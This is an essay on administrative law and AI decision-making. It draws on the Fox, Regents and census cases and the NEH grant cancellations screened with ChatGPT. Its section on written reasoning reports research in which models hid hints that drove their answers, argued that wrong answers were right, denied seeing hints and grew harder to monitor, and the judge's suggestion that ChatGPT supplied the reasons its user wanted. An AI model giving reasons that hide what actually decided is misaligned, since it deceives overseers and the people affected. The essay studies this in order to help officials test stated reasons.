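The Federal Communications Commission enforces a ban on indecent language in daytime and evening broadcasts. For years it treated a swear word more strictly when it was used literally, to describe sex or excretion, than when it was used as an expletive. It would act on an expletive only if the use was deliberate and repeated. Then the singer Bono used the F-word once during a broadcast of the Golden Globe Awards. The Commission's staff found this acceptable under the existing policy. In 2004 the full Commission overruled them, announced that a single expletive could be indecent, and declared its earlier rulings to the contrary "no longer good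 law". It did not fine the network, NBC, which had had no warning. It later applied the new policy to two awards shows on Fox, again without a penalty.

An appeals court set aside the Fox orders, requiring the Commission to explain why its original reasons no longer settled the matter and why the new policy served the statute at least as well as the old one. Five U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected this requirement in *Federal Communications Commission et al. v. Fox Television Stations, Inc., et al.* (2009). Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that nothing in the APA requires judges to review a change of policy more strictly than an initial policy.

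Under Scalia's test, an agency must normally show that it knows it is changing position. It may not depart from a policy silently or ignore rules that are still in force. The statute must permit the new policy, and the agency must have good reasons for it. The agency must also believe that the new policy is better, and Scalia thought a deliberate change was enough to show this. It doesn't have to convince a judge that its new reasons are better than the old ones.

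The agency must say more when its new policy rests on factual findings that contradict those behind the old policy, or when people have serious reliance interests in the old policy. In either case, it must explain why it is disregarding those facts or interests.

The Commission passed the test easily. It had openly disowned its old position and had sensible reasons for the new one: the word offends because of its sexual meaning however a speaker uses it, a blanket exemption for single uses would probably encourage more of them, and broadcasters could now bleep words out more easily. It had no study showing that one swear word harms a child, but Scalia did not ask for one, because nobody could run a study that deliberately exposed children to indecent programmes for years.

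Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, thought *State Farm* required more. A writer on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy took a similar view. He or she wanted agencies to explain the change as well as the new policy, and doubted that this would add much work.

The difference matters to later decision-makers. Suppose a third group of commissioners inherits the swearing policy. Under Scalia's test, they may find good reasons for the strict policy and good reasons for the lenient one, but no comparison of the two. They would have to make that comparison themselves, years after the people who knew both policies had left.

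### What people have built on the old decision

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Encino Motorcars, LLC v. Navarro* (2016) concerned service advisers, the employees who sell repair work at car dealerships. A 1970 Labor Department regulation gave them a right to overtime pay. In 1978 the department decided in a letter that dealers could be exempt from paying it, and named the section of the 1970 regulation from which it was departing. It confirmed the exemption in 1987, but in 2011 it returned to its original view with almost no explanation.

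According to Justia's summary of the 2016 ruling, the justices held that the department had not given the reasoned explanation required when it changed a position that dealers had relied on. The lower court therefore could not give the 2011 regulation controlling weight. The department could still have changed its position, as it had in 1978, if it had addressed the industry's decades of reliance on the exemption.

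In *Regents*, the DACA case, the Supreme Court extended this protection to people whose position had always been temporary. It required the department to assess whether, and how seriously, people had relied on the programme, and then to weigh their interests against its policy concerns. Notice & Comment's *The Change-in-Position Doctrine After Centro de Trabajadores (D.C. Cir.)* points out that this duty applies to how an agency ends a policy as well as whether it does. The department should at least have considered winding DACA down in a way that took account of people's plans.

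The agency only has to weigh reliance interests, and may decide that something else matters more. *Interrogation of Regents and Administrative Reliance Interests* (Engelberg-Nolan, 2026) finds it unclear who may raise a reliance interest, which interests count and how far an agency must consider them. Engelberg-Nolan also thinks *Regents* has let lower courts review agencies more searchingly than they should.

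In June 2026, a federal court in Washington found that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had not adequately explained why it ended a rule on clean-energy tax credits. The IRS had long treated a developer as having begun construction, and so as eligible for the credits, once it had met 5 per cent of a project's cost. It ended this rule in a 2025 notice. *Federal Tax Procedure* (2026), a tax-law blog, quotes the court's reason, which was that the agency had "actively invited" reliance by repeating its earlier approach. Businesses had arranged their projects, loans and contracts around the rule, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Week in Insights* (2026).

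### Whether anything has changed

*FDA v. Wages & White Lion Investments* (2025) turned the test into two questions. A judge first asks whether the agency changed its position. If it did, the judge asks whether the agency showed that it knew about the change, gave good reasons and considered serious reliance interests. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *Summer 2025 Fourth Edition Update Memo*, a supplement to a law textbook, reprints most of the opinion.

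Companies needed FDA approval to sell flavoured e-cigarettes lawfully. In 2018 and 2019 the FDA told manufacturers that it would not insist on any particular kind of study. In 2021 it refused more than a million products, saying that the companies had offered no randomised trial, long-term study of users or other sufficiently reliable evidence. The companies complained that it had switched to a stricter standard. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the FDA's earlier advice was too noncommittal for the refusals to contradict it. The companies also had no serious reliance interest in their guesses about how the agency would use its discretion.

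The FDA did admit one change. It had told companies that their marketing plans, which described how they would keep e-cigarettes away from children, were critical to its review. When the applications arrived, covering 6.5 million products, it decided "for the sake of efficiency" not to evaluate the plans. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the lower court to reconsider whether this had affected the result. An agency that uses a model to get through a backlog could easily make the same mistake, by leaving out a kind of evidence it had told people to send.

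The test has another limit when the law leaves the agency no choice. According to Notice & Comment, a federal appeals court in Washington has held that an agency need not explain a new reading of a statute if the judges themselves find that the statute clearly requires it. The court called sending such a case back to the agency "a useless formality", the phrase the government had used unsuccessfully in *Regents*. An agency must still explain changes it was free not to make.

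### How a stated reason reaches the next case

New officials usually keep their predecessors' decisions. In *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright*, Bressman and Stack (2025) examined two decades of regulations that the main appeals court for agency cases had upheld, and found that agencies had seldom reversed their interpretations of statutes. The sample excludes regulations that the court struck down, so it may overstate how consistent agencies are, but the finding is evidence against the common complaint that they keep changing their minds.

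The law demands little of an official who continues a policy, but she still has to know what the policy is. In *Giving Reasons* (1995), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explains how stated reasons help. A reason is normally broader than the decision it supports, so anyone who gives one is committed, at least provisionally, to deciding other cases the same way if the reason covers them, or to explaining why they differ. Schauer saw this commitment as a burden on the person who gives the reason, who can't foresee all those cases, but it is the main benefit for a successor, who can apply the reason to cases her predecessor never saw.

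Suppose a city uses a language model to decide whether cafés may put tables on the pavement. The model refuses a café on Mill Street because the tables would leave 1.2 metres of clear pavement, and a wheelchair user needs 1.5. The city later retires the model, and an official takes over. A florist on another street wants to put out buckets of flowers that would leave 1.3 metres. The model never dealt with a florist, but its reason also applies to the buckets, so the official refuses. A bakery's tables would leave two metres, so that reason doesn't apply, and she approves them unless she finds some other objection. She has continued the model's decision-making without knowing how the model worked internally.

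If the reason had been "tables obstruct pedestrians", it would have ruled out every café in the city, including the 40 that the model had approved. The official couldn't follow both the reason and the approvals, so she would have to look for the limit that the reason left out. She might find the 1.5-metre limit by comparing the approved sites with the refused ones, but she should record it as her own reconstruction, not as the model's original reason.

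The reason could also be too narrow. "The tables at 14 Mill Street would block the way on market days" explains this refusal, but Mill Street is the only street with a market. The official learns nothing from this reason about other streets, or about whether the café could have its tables out on the other six days.

A cautious official may prefer narrow reasons because, as Schauer pointed out, broad ones will commit her in later cases. A language model has no such motive. When it decides the next application, it also doesn't have its reason for the Mill Street refusal unless the software supplies it. The commitment therefore has to be the agency's, and the agency can give the model its earlier reasons or check new decisions against them.

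Before the official relies on a reason, she can test it on old cases. If the 1.5-metre rule gives the same result as the model in 195 of 200 past applications, she can adopt it and look into the other five. If it matches only 130, the model's approvals and refusals must have depended on something else as well. She can do this test without the model, using only the plans and the decisions.

She should also check that the reason still applies. If the city has since widened Mill Street, she can see from the recorded reason that the refusal no longer serves a purpose. If the file contained only the word "refused", she could not tell this and might keep the café's tables off the pavement unnecessarily.

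The *Wages* opinion treats extension similarly. The FDA had never explicitly told manufacturers to compare fruit and dessert flavours with tobacco flavours. But it had told them to compare products, and had said that sweet flavours worried it because they attract children. The justices held that in demanding this comparison the FDA had "extended, not reversed" its guidance. They noted that the companies had tried to make the comparison themselves, which suggested that they had understood what the agency's reasons implied.

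### Whether people must answer the machine's reasons

If an agency issued a model's output as its own policy, the policy belongs to the agency, so officials who reverse it probably have to meet the *Fox* test, as they would for a human predecessor's policy. It is less clear whether the test should be stricter or looser when the predecessor was a machine.

The argument for requiring more is that a later decision-maker may otherwise discard something the system had learned. Suppose a benefits model sends every claim from one medical clinic for a second check because the clinic has been submitting the same scanned letter for different patients. A new manager sees no point in the checks and stops them to reduce delays, without opening the file that records the reason for them. Reducing delays is a good reason, so she has met the basic *Fox* requirement. If she had been required to explain why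 the original reason no longer held, as the appeals court wanted in *Fox*, she would have found the letters.

Pierce reports that the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government in the Supreme Court, used to change the government's legal position about once every two years. A recent study he cites found as many as 20 changes in three years. People who took over from an AI system could make far more reversals in an afternoon by changing one setting.

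The argument for demanding less of later decision-makers is that a duty to rebut an AI system's reasons would entrench the system. A model can attach ten pages of reasons to each of 100,000 decisions overnight. If people had to rebut them all before changing a decision, they would never finish, and a system that gave bad reasons at great length would be the hardest to remove. Rehnquist's argument also supports demanding less. He let new officials reweigh costs and benefits because voters had chosen the new administration. Nobody votes for a model, so its weighing of costs and benefits deserves no more protection than a former official's.

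Some writers think it is already too hard for human governments to change course. *Tossing Sand In The Regulatory Gears* (2024) argues that the Supreme Court has altered administrative law in several ways that make it harder for agencies to respond to new problems. Dreeben, writing in the Yale Law Journal Forum, concludes that when the Solicitor General's office thinks one of its earlier positions is wrong, it should normally give the Court its best current view of the law, but should be very careful about changing positions because doing so can damage its credibility.

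The *Fox* test, with its two exceptions, seems about right for people who take over from a model. They should record that they are reversing its decision and why they prefer the new policy, without having to prove the model wrong. The exception for factual findings would protect much of the knowledge worth keeping. The manager's new policy assumes that the clinic's letters are genuine, so she would have to address the evidence in the file that they are not. She should not have to address the model's unsupported claim that the clinic is suspicious, however long. An operator who wanted the system's work to last would then have a reason to save the evidence as well as the argument.

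A later decision-maker can address evidence against her plan only if she can find it, and she can't search a million files. For each general policy the system follows, the agency should keep a short list of the findings that support it, with links to the evidence. If no such list exists, she should be free to go ahead, because the operator had the chance to record the findings and didn't.

The manager owes something to the people who relied on the model's decisions, though not to the model itself. A café owner who bought furniture after the city's model approved his tables has as strong a claim as if an official had signed the permit, and he may not know whether the model or an official decided. If the manager now wants two metres of clear pavement, she should consider letting existing cafés keep their tables for the rest of the season.

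People may also take back control of a system because it has gone wrong, and have no time to study the reasons for its decisions, so they should be able to stop it immediately. Stopping new decisions doesn't cancel the old ones, so they can consider evidence and reliance when they decide what to do permanently.

### When one model replaces another

The decision-maker that replaces a model will often be the next version of that model. An agency that buys a commercial model may get a new version every few months, and its staff may regard the change as routine maintenance. Caputo proposes a "material-model-change trigger", a legal rule specifying when an update amounts to amending the rule that the system applies. Such an update would have to go through a formal process. For the *Wages* test, the trigger would determine whether the agency has changed its position.

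The agency can find out whether a new model decides cases differently by running it and the old one on the same past cases. Inspecting the models can't settle the question. Suppose a city gives 1,000 past applications for pavement tables to both versions, and they disagree on 70. Some of those disagreements may be due to chance. If the old version gives different answers on 20 applications when the city runs it twice, roughly 50 of the 70 disagreements need an explanation.

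The city should count the applications whose outcomes changed, not just compare approval rates. If the new version refuses 35 cafés that the old one approved and approves 35 that the old one refused, the approval rate stays the same.

Staff then read the cases that changed. They may find that the old version misread some plans and the new one reads them correctly, in which case the city's position is the same and the new version applies it better. But they may find that the new version refuses tables that leave between 1.5 and 1.8 metres, in which case the city has adopted a stricter rule without anyone deciding to. Under Scalia's opinion in *Fox*, agencies may not depart from a policy silently, and an unexamined update could depart from policy this way for every applicant in the city on the same day.

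The supplier's test scores may be a good reason to buy the new version, but they would not justify the stricter rule that a café leave 1.8 metres. The city must either adopt that figure as its own policy and give reasons for it, or instruct the new version to keep to 1.5 metres.

It is hard to decide how large a change should set off the trigger. Caputo himself complains about the burden of procedure, citing a recent revision to a federal limit on fine particles in the air that took three years and 700,000 public comments to change one number. If every update needed a process like that, agencies would be stuck with old models, or with none once the supplier withdrew them. A sensible trigger would ignore changes that only correct mistakes. It would apply when the grounds of decision change, even in a few cases, or when the changes mainly affect one group of people.

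Small updates can also add up. Five successive versions might each move the line by a few centimetres, and none would look important next to the one before. The city should therefore keep a fixed set of old applications and their decisions, and use it to compare each new version with the policy it last approved openly. While it still has access to a version, it should also measure how often that version decides the same application differently when run again. Otherwise it will not later be able to tell a change of policy from chance.

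## Whether the stated reasons are the ones that decided

When a model's stated rule doesn't fit many of its past decisions, something else must have influenced them. Human officials create the same problem when they give one reason and act on another, and judges rarely look for such pretexts.

### Why judges rarely question officials

In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Secretary of Agriculture had fixed the maximum fees that agents could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The trial court let the agents' lawyers question him about how he had studied the enormous record and whom he had consulted, and they emphasized that he had disregarded an official's memo. Justice Frankfurter, who wrote the first *Chenery* opinion two years later, held that the Secretary should never have had to answer. Nobody can make a judge testify about how he studied a case, and Frankfurter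 thought administrators deserved the same respect.

Judges also presume that officials have done their duty properly unless there is clear evidence to the contrary, a rule the Supreme Court stated in *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1926). Government would be hard to run otherwise, because a department that issues thousands of decisions a month can't send the person who signed each one to court. But the presumption means that judges normally take the stated reasons as the real ones. Challengers can seldom make the strong showing of bad faith that *Overton Park* requires, because the agency usually holds the evidence.

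The Supreme Court found a pretext in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). In March 2018 the Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department wanted the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Papers that the government later added to the record showed that Ross had begun working towards the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was then thinking about voting rights. His staff tried and failed to get the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office in the Justice Department to ask for the data. They then turned to the Justice Department's civil rights lawyers, and contributed heavily to the request letter that Ross cited. When the Census Bureau offered to discuss better ways of getting the data, the Justice Department declined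 to meet.

Chief Justice Roberts concluded that the voting-rights reason was contrived. He accepted that officials may arrive with firm preferences, and that judges can't reject a stated reason just because there were also unstated ones. But the Justice Department's request did not explain Ross's decision, and Roberts wrote that agencies must offer "genuine justifications for important decisions". Earlier in the opinion he had found the decision reasonable on the evidence, so the citizenship question would have survived if the stated reason had been the real one. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never before cancelled a decision solely because it doubted the sincerity of an adequate reason. The administration dropped the question a few weeks later.

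The outcome of the case depended on emails and memos showing what Ross's staff had been doing before he announced a reason. Seven years later, similar evidence showed how two government employees had used a chatbot to help cancel research grants.

### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds research, archives, documentaries and teaching. Expert panels review each proposal, a council of private citizens advises on it, and the agency's chair decides. An official who had worked there for about 20 years could recall only a couple of cancelled grants, where the recipient had broken the terms. In early April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants at once, worth over $100 million. The federal judge Colleen McMahon described how this happened in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*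 (May 2026).

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI) and several related causes. NEH staff reviewed the grants made since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. On 12 March they met Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), neither of whom had experience awarding grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot", and had sorted the results into lists, one of them titled "Craziest Grants". The Constitutional Accountability Center, an advocacy group, points out on its page *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* that there were no similar searches for "white" or "heterosexual".

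Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked as not applicable. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and give a reason in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and he testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications.

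ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry persuaded cities to change their building codes. Its explanation described the industry's lobbying and ended with "#DEI". It also answered yes for a project to recover damaged ancient writings attributed to Moses, because they would shed light on Jewish thought, and for a plan to digitise books with movable paper flaps, which it described as "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts". It gave the same answer for an anthology of short stories about the Holocaust by Soviet Jewish writers. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) adds the example of a whaling museum that had hoped to give its visitors an "inclusive" experience.

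Nobody told Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chair, that a chatbot had written the explanations on the lists he received. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a grant whose "DEI rationale" showed no DEI component, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. McDonald later agreed under oath that some of the explanations made no sense.

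Fox sent the cancellation letters from an address outside the agency, with a signature that McDonald had not typed. One version gave as grounds that the grant no longer served the agency's priorities, that its holder had failed to comply with the terms, and that the agency was redirecting its money to the President's agenda. The letter did not mention DEI or ChatGPT. According to McMahon, DOGE had not checked whether any recipient had broken the terms.

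The historian of plastics could therefore find three accounts of why the grant had ended. The letter cited a breach of terms and a change of priorities, while the spreadsheet cited a connection to DEI. McDonald testified that the objective was to start again with "a clean slate" after the previous administration. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 grants awarded under President Biden. Unless ChatGPT answered yes nearly every time, its answers can't have made much difference to which grants were cancelled.

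A later chair who had only the letters would think that more than 1,400 scholars and institutions had broken their agreements. By law the chair may count a serious failure against a recipient who applies again, so the false reason could keep that recipient from getting another grant.

### How the prompt came to light

The government's first version of the administrative record contained 27 documents by McMahon's count. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, puts the number at 23. All of the documents came from NEH, none mentioned ChatGPT, and they did not show how anyone had chosen the grants. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that this was not the "whole record" that the APA requires. She ordered the government to complete it and allowed the plaintiffs to gather evidence and question officials. In January 2026 the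 government produced about 3,700 more documents but withheld 96 as privileged, until she ordered it to hand those over too.

The prompt and the spreadsheet of ChatGPT's answers were in this later material. The law required them to be in the record from the start, but the plaintiffs saw them only because they had sued and the judge had insisted. Judging by the document numbers, the agency's own file seems to have included the staff's ratings and McDonald's email. A successor reading that file could have learned that DOGE had made the decisions, but not how it had made them.

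On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs on three grounds. The government violated the First Amendment by cancelling grants because of the views it associated with them. It denied people equal protection by using race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose which grants to cancel. And DOGE had no legal power to cancel NEH grants. The ruling did not rest on arbitrary agency action, although the National Law Review's *Defunding DEI Hits a Legal Wall* (2026) describes the use of ChatGPT as evidence of it. McMahon left the APA claims undecided, partly because two emergency orders from the Supreme Court in 2025 had made it doubtful that her court could hear such claims about grant money. So no court has decided in this case whether a sentence from a chatbot counts as a reasoned explanation.

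The government appealed on 6 July 2026, according to the Clearinghouse. One of the plaintiffs, the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), is pursuing a separate appeal over the closure of NEH offices and programmes.

The government had argued that ChatGPT's answers merely gave "context" and had not tainted the final decisions. According to Ascher, McMahon replied that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion. Ascher considers such open evidence of a discriminatory motive extremely rare in constitutional cases. An official who screens grants in her head leaves no record of the question she used, but Fox had to type his into ChatGPT. A saved prompt may therefore be better evidence of a human motive than ordinary paperwork, at least until officials learn to word their prompts more carefully.

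McMahon also suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated question that Fox wanted reasons to cancel, and supplied them to satisfy him. If so, the request would have influenced the answers without appearing in any of the explanations. She offered this as a guess, but researchers have tested whether models behave this way.

### Experiments on written reasoning

Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful if it accurately reflects what produced the answer, which this report calls fidelity. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a much-cited test of this, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Its researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers, or attached data that appeared to give the answer away. If a model switched to the hinted answer,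 the hint had almost certainly caused the change, and a faithful account would have mentioned it.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) puts the rate at under 20 per cent, which is true of many combinations of model and hint but not of the averages. When Anthropic trained a model further by rewarding it for correct answers, the model's reasoning became more faithful at first but stopped improving at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on a harder one.

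Another part of the study comes closer to pretext. The researchers trained models in settings where picking a hinted wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to pick it more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most settings they mentioned the hint in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. They often argued that the wrong answer was right. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier findings in which models wrote that they could see no hint in the question while using it to answer.

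These experiments infer the influence of a hint from changes in the answer. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) instead traced which internal features led Claude 3.5 Haiku to its answers. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the rough size of the total and another worked out that the last digit must be 5, and together they gave 95. Asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, which is a correct way to do the sum but not the way the model had done it.

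The researchers also asked for a calculation involving the cosine of a large number, which the model could not do internally, and suggested an answer. This time the model wrote out its steps before answering. The steps would have looked like an ordinary calculation to a reader, but the tracing showed that the model had started from the suggested answer and worked backwards to find an intermediate figure that would lead to it. However, the method gave the researchers a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

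*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the hint experiments make written reasoning look worse than it is, because reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint may lead a model to a good argument, and that argument may then produce the answer. The paper tested this on three fairly small models with multi-step questions. It is a fair point about the word "faithful", but it is less reassuring for a successor. Suppose a caseworker's note in a file prompts the model to look for inconsistencies in a claim, and the model finds one and refuses the claim. The inconsistency is a real reason. But the next claimant with the same inconsistency and no note may be paid, and the official who inherits both files won't know why.

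Brevity doesn't seem to explain the omissions either. In Anthropic's study, the reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it.

More recent work examines when the written steps affect the answer. Researchers can cut the reasoning short, plant a mistake in it or reword it, and see whether the answer changes. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* plants errors in the reasoning to see whether they carry through into the rest of the text, and finds that the effect depends on the difficulty of the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews studies with consistent results, in which reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right, but can be "performative" when the model settled on an answer early and kept writing. The paper also compares the steps that look important to a reader with the steps that matter, and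 as its title suggests, readers should not confuse the two.

This gives an official some idea of where to be careful. If a benefits model had to add up twelve months of income from bank statements, it probably needed the written steps to get the total, and she can check the arithmetic line by line. But a model that refused a claim because the applicant's account was "not credible" may have reached that conclusion before writing anything, so its stated reasons may have played no part in the decision.

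Which text the agency saves also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the intermediate reasoning of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with their final answers, and checks whether each mentions a hint the model was given. As its title suggests, a model can acknowledge an influence in its reasoning and leave it out of the answer. In that case, an agency that keeps only the answer loses the text that disclosed the influence.

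An agency also cannot assume that the next model's reasoning will be easier to monitor. *Lie to Me* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well an observer can use the reasoning to spot what the model is doing. It describes earlier work in which monitorability varied sharply between model families, and some models seemed faithful but were hard to monitor because they left out key factors. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor. If the same happens with other developers' models, an agency could save all of a model's reasoning and still learn less from it after each upgrade.

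### Testing a reason from outside

An official who can run the model again can test the written reasons rather than take them on trust. She can run a single case with and without one feature, as the hint experiments do with a question.

Suppose a city's model refuses a woman a council flat, and the stated reason is that her payslips are out of date. Her file also contains a note from a caseworker who suspects that she sublet her last home. The stated reason doesn't mention the note. An official later runs the case 20 times exactly as recorded, and the model refuses 19 times. When she replaces the old payslips with current ones, it still refuses 18 times out of 20. When she restores the old payslips and removes the note, it refuses only 4 times out of 20. The payslips made almost no difference, and the note probably decided the case.

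A single run with the new payslips could have come out either way by chance, so she could have learned nothing from it. Repeating the runs also shows how consistently the model reaches the same decision. If the model had refused in only 11 of the first 20 runs, the original decision could almost as easily have gone the other way, and she would have a good reason to decide the case afresh without looking further.

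The test can mislead her in a few ways. If the payslips and the note were each enough for a refusal, removing either one would change nothing, and she might wrongly conclude that neither mattered, so she also has to remove both together. Some changes alter more than she intends. If she changes the address to see whether the neighbourhood counted against the applicant, she also changes the applicant's distance from work and the rent the applicant has been paying. She may also not think of every factor to test, but she can find others by removing the documents in the file one at a time. With 30 documents and 20 runs for each, that makes 600 runs, which a computer can do unattended.

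Fox's prompt would be easy to test this way. Someone could give ChatGPT the description of the plastics project again and ask whether it related at all to free enterprise, or to national security. If ChatGPT found a connection each time, the "yes" in the spreadsheet would reflect the question more than the project. The result would be only suggestive unless the tester had the same version of ChatGPT.

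The official can run these tests only if the agency recorded the inputs and the exact model version when the model made the decision. Editing the model's written reasoning, as researchers do, requires more access than many suppliers give. Some show their customers only a summary of that reasoning.

An official can also compare the reasons with logs that the system does not write, since the system's own record isn't independent evidence that it is accurate. The server that stores the documents can record which files the software opened and when. The office's telephone system can record whether anyone rang the applicant's employer. If the model's reasons cite a medical report that the server never sent, that part of the reasons is false. In the NEH case, a log of the agency's application files might have shown within minutes that Fox and Cavanaugh had opened none of them. The plaintiffs learned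 this from testimony, nearly a year after the cancellations.

Logs are better at disproving stated reasons than at confirming them. A log can show that the server never sent the medical report, so the model could not have relied on it. But if the server did send the report, the model may still have ignored it. Running the case again without the report would show whether the model probably relied on it.

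### People misreport their reasons too

Someone defending an AI system could reply that people's stated reasons are no more reliable. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had mattered when asked. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then used a card trick to hand them the other photograph. Most people didn't notice, and they explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected.

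The resemblance to the hint experiments is striking, and the objection is partly right, because a sincere official can give a false account of her reasons and the law does little about it. The census ruling dealt with a contrived reason, and it would not have helped if Ross had honestly believed the voting-rights explanation and been wrong about his own reasons. An agency that accepts an official's written reasons without being certain they are the real ones has no good reason to demand that certainty for a model's.

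But people leave other evidence of why they acted. In the NEH case, the plaintiffs' lawyers questioned Fox, Cavanaugh, McDonald and another senior official, and much of what they said contradicted the letters. Colleagues had also written to grant holders to say that DOGE had made the decision. If a single model had screened the grants, written the letters and sent them, there would have been no colleagues to contradict it.

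Different people also tend to make different mistakes. One caseworker may be hard on applicants who arrive late and another on those with untidy handwriting, so an applicant who appeals to a different person has some chance of a fairer hearing. If a city uses one model, the same hidden influence affects every application, and will probably affect appeals too if the model handles them.

A hidden influence is easier to find in a model's decision than in a person's. Nobody could ask Ross to decide about the census again without his earlier plans, but an official can rerun a model 20 times without a caseworker's note and see whether the decision changes. She can do this only if the agency has kept what she needs to run the model.

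She would also be free of the restraint in *Morgan*, because a model loses no time or independence when someone runs it again. The presumption that officials act properly doesn't carry over easily either, because it assumes that they know their duty and have something to lose by neglecting it. A court could still presume that the people who ran the model acted in good faith, without presuming that the model's paragraph describes what happened.

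Judges might reasonably give more weight to a model's reasons if the agency had tested them. Each month, the agency could take a random sample of refusals, remove the stated ground from each file and run the case again. It should do this while it still has the version of the model that made the decisions. Suppose the outcome changes in 160 of 200 sampled refusals. The agency can file that result with the decisions, along with a list of the other 40. The successor would then know roughly how far to trust the stated reasons in untested cases. If most of the 40 contained a caseworker's note, she would also know which files to open first.

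## Whether a reader can use the record

A stated reason can be the real one and still be useless to the next official. "The application did not meet the criteria" is true of every refusal a city issues. A list of 4,000 weighted factors may also be true, but nobody could decide the next case from it. An official can test a record's fidelity by running the model again, but to test its adequacy, someone has to try to work from the record.

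### Ten questions about one decision

Brandes, who proposed the automated check on when a record was made, notes that organisations keep the papers that went into a decision and the outcome, but often lose the record of which rule somebody applied, to what material, and with what limits. Later readers then take the outcome to mean more than it did.

In one invented case, a campaign team asks to publish a photograph on its own website and in paid social media. The licence and the consent of the person pictured cover only the website, in three countries, for six months, so the reviewers grant the request only for that use. If the file contains only the word "released", a colleague who finds the photograph next year may put it in an advertisement.

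For Brandes, a sufficient record must be true, and it must let somebody with no other information, apart from the documents it cites, do four things: explain why the decision-maker reached this outcome, bound it (know what people may rely on it for), re-derive it or see exactly why that is impossible, and challenge it. He derives ten questions from these uses and tests each one by imagining a record that answers only the other nine and asking which use the reader would lose.

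The table applies his questions, slightly reworded, to the Mill Street café whose tables would have left too little pavement. The answers are invented.

| Question | Uses that depend on it | Answer in the café's file |
|---|---|---|
| Who asserted what? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | The owner asked to put six tables outside from May to September |
| Why was the matter not already settled? | Explain, bound | The owner's plan shows 1.6 metres of clear pavement, but a photograph shows a lamp post that leaves 1.2 |
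| What material did the decision rest on? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | The plan, the photograph and the city's pavement rules |
| Who or what decided? | Explain, challenge | The city's model, in a named version; no official reviewed the case |
| Which rule applied, and how? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | A wheelchair user needs 1.5 metres between the tables and the nearest obstacle |
| What was the outcome, and where and for how long does it hold? | All four | Refused, for this layout and this summer |
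| What does the outcome not establish? | Bound | That the café may have no tables at all, or that the owner meant to mislead |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | Bound, challenge | The lamp post and the kerb stay where they are |
| Can a reader repeat the decision, and which parts can she not repeat? | Re-derive | Yes, except for the judgement that the photograph was more reliable than the plan |
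| On what grounds, and where, can someone challenge it? | Challenge | The owner can send a new measurement to the permits office |

An official who takes over from the model can use this file to apply the 1.5-metre rule to the florist, and she will know to reopen the refusal if the city moves the lamp post.

It would help her less if she wanted to change the policy. None of the ten questions covers the alternatives the decision-maker rejected, the omission that led the court to overturn the airbag decision in *State Farm*. If a city had considered 1.3 metres with passing places, for example, she would want to know why it chose 1.5. The list also leaves out what people later built on the decision, which someone has to add afterwards.

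### Why a false record can pass every check

Public bodies make so many decisions that they would like software to check the records. Brandes separates four properties to show how far software can go:

- **Conformance** means that the record has the required form. Every field has something in it, and the dates and cross-references agree.
- **Adequacy**, which only a reader can judge, concerns whether the answers are specific enough to use.
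- **Fidelity** would mean, in the café's file, that the model did see the photograph and did apply the 1.5-metre rule.
- **Merits** concern whether the decision was right.

A sufficient record must be adequate and faithful to what happened, but the decision it records need not be correct. EU judges similarly distinguish inadequate reasons from mistaken ones. General-purpose checks can establish only whether a record conforms to the required form. A check that reads only the record cannot compare it with what happened, so it gives the same result for a true record and a false one with the same form.

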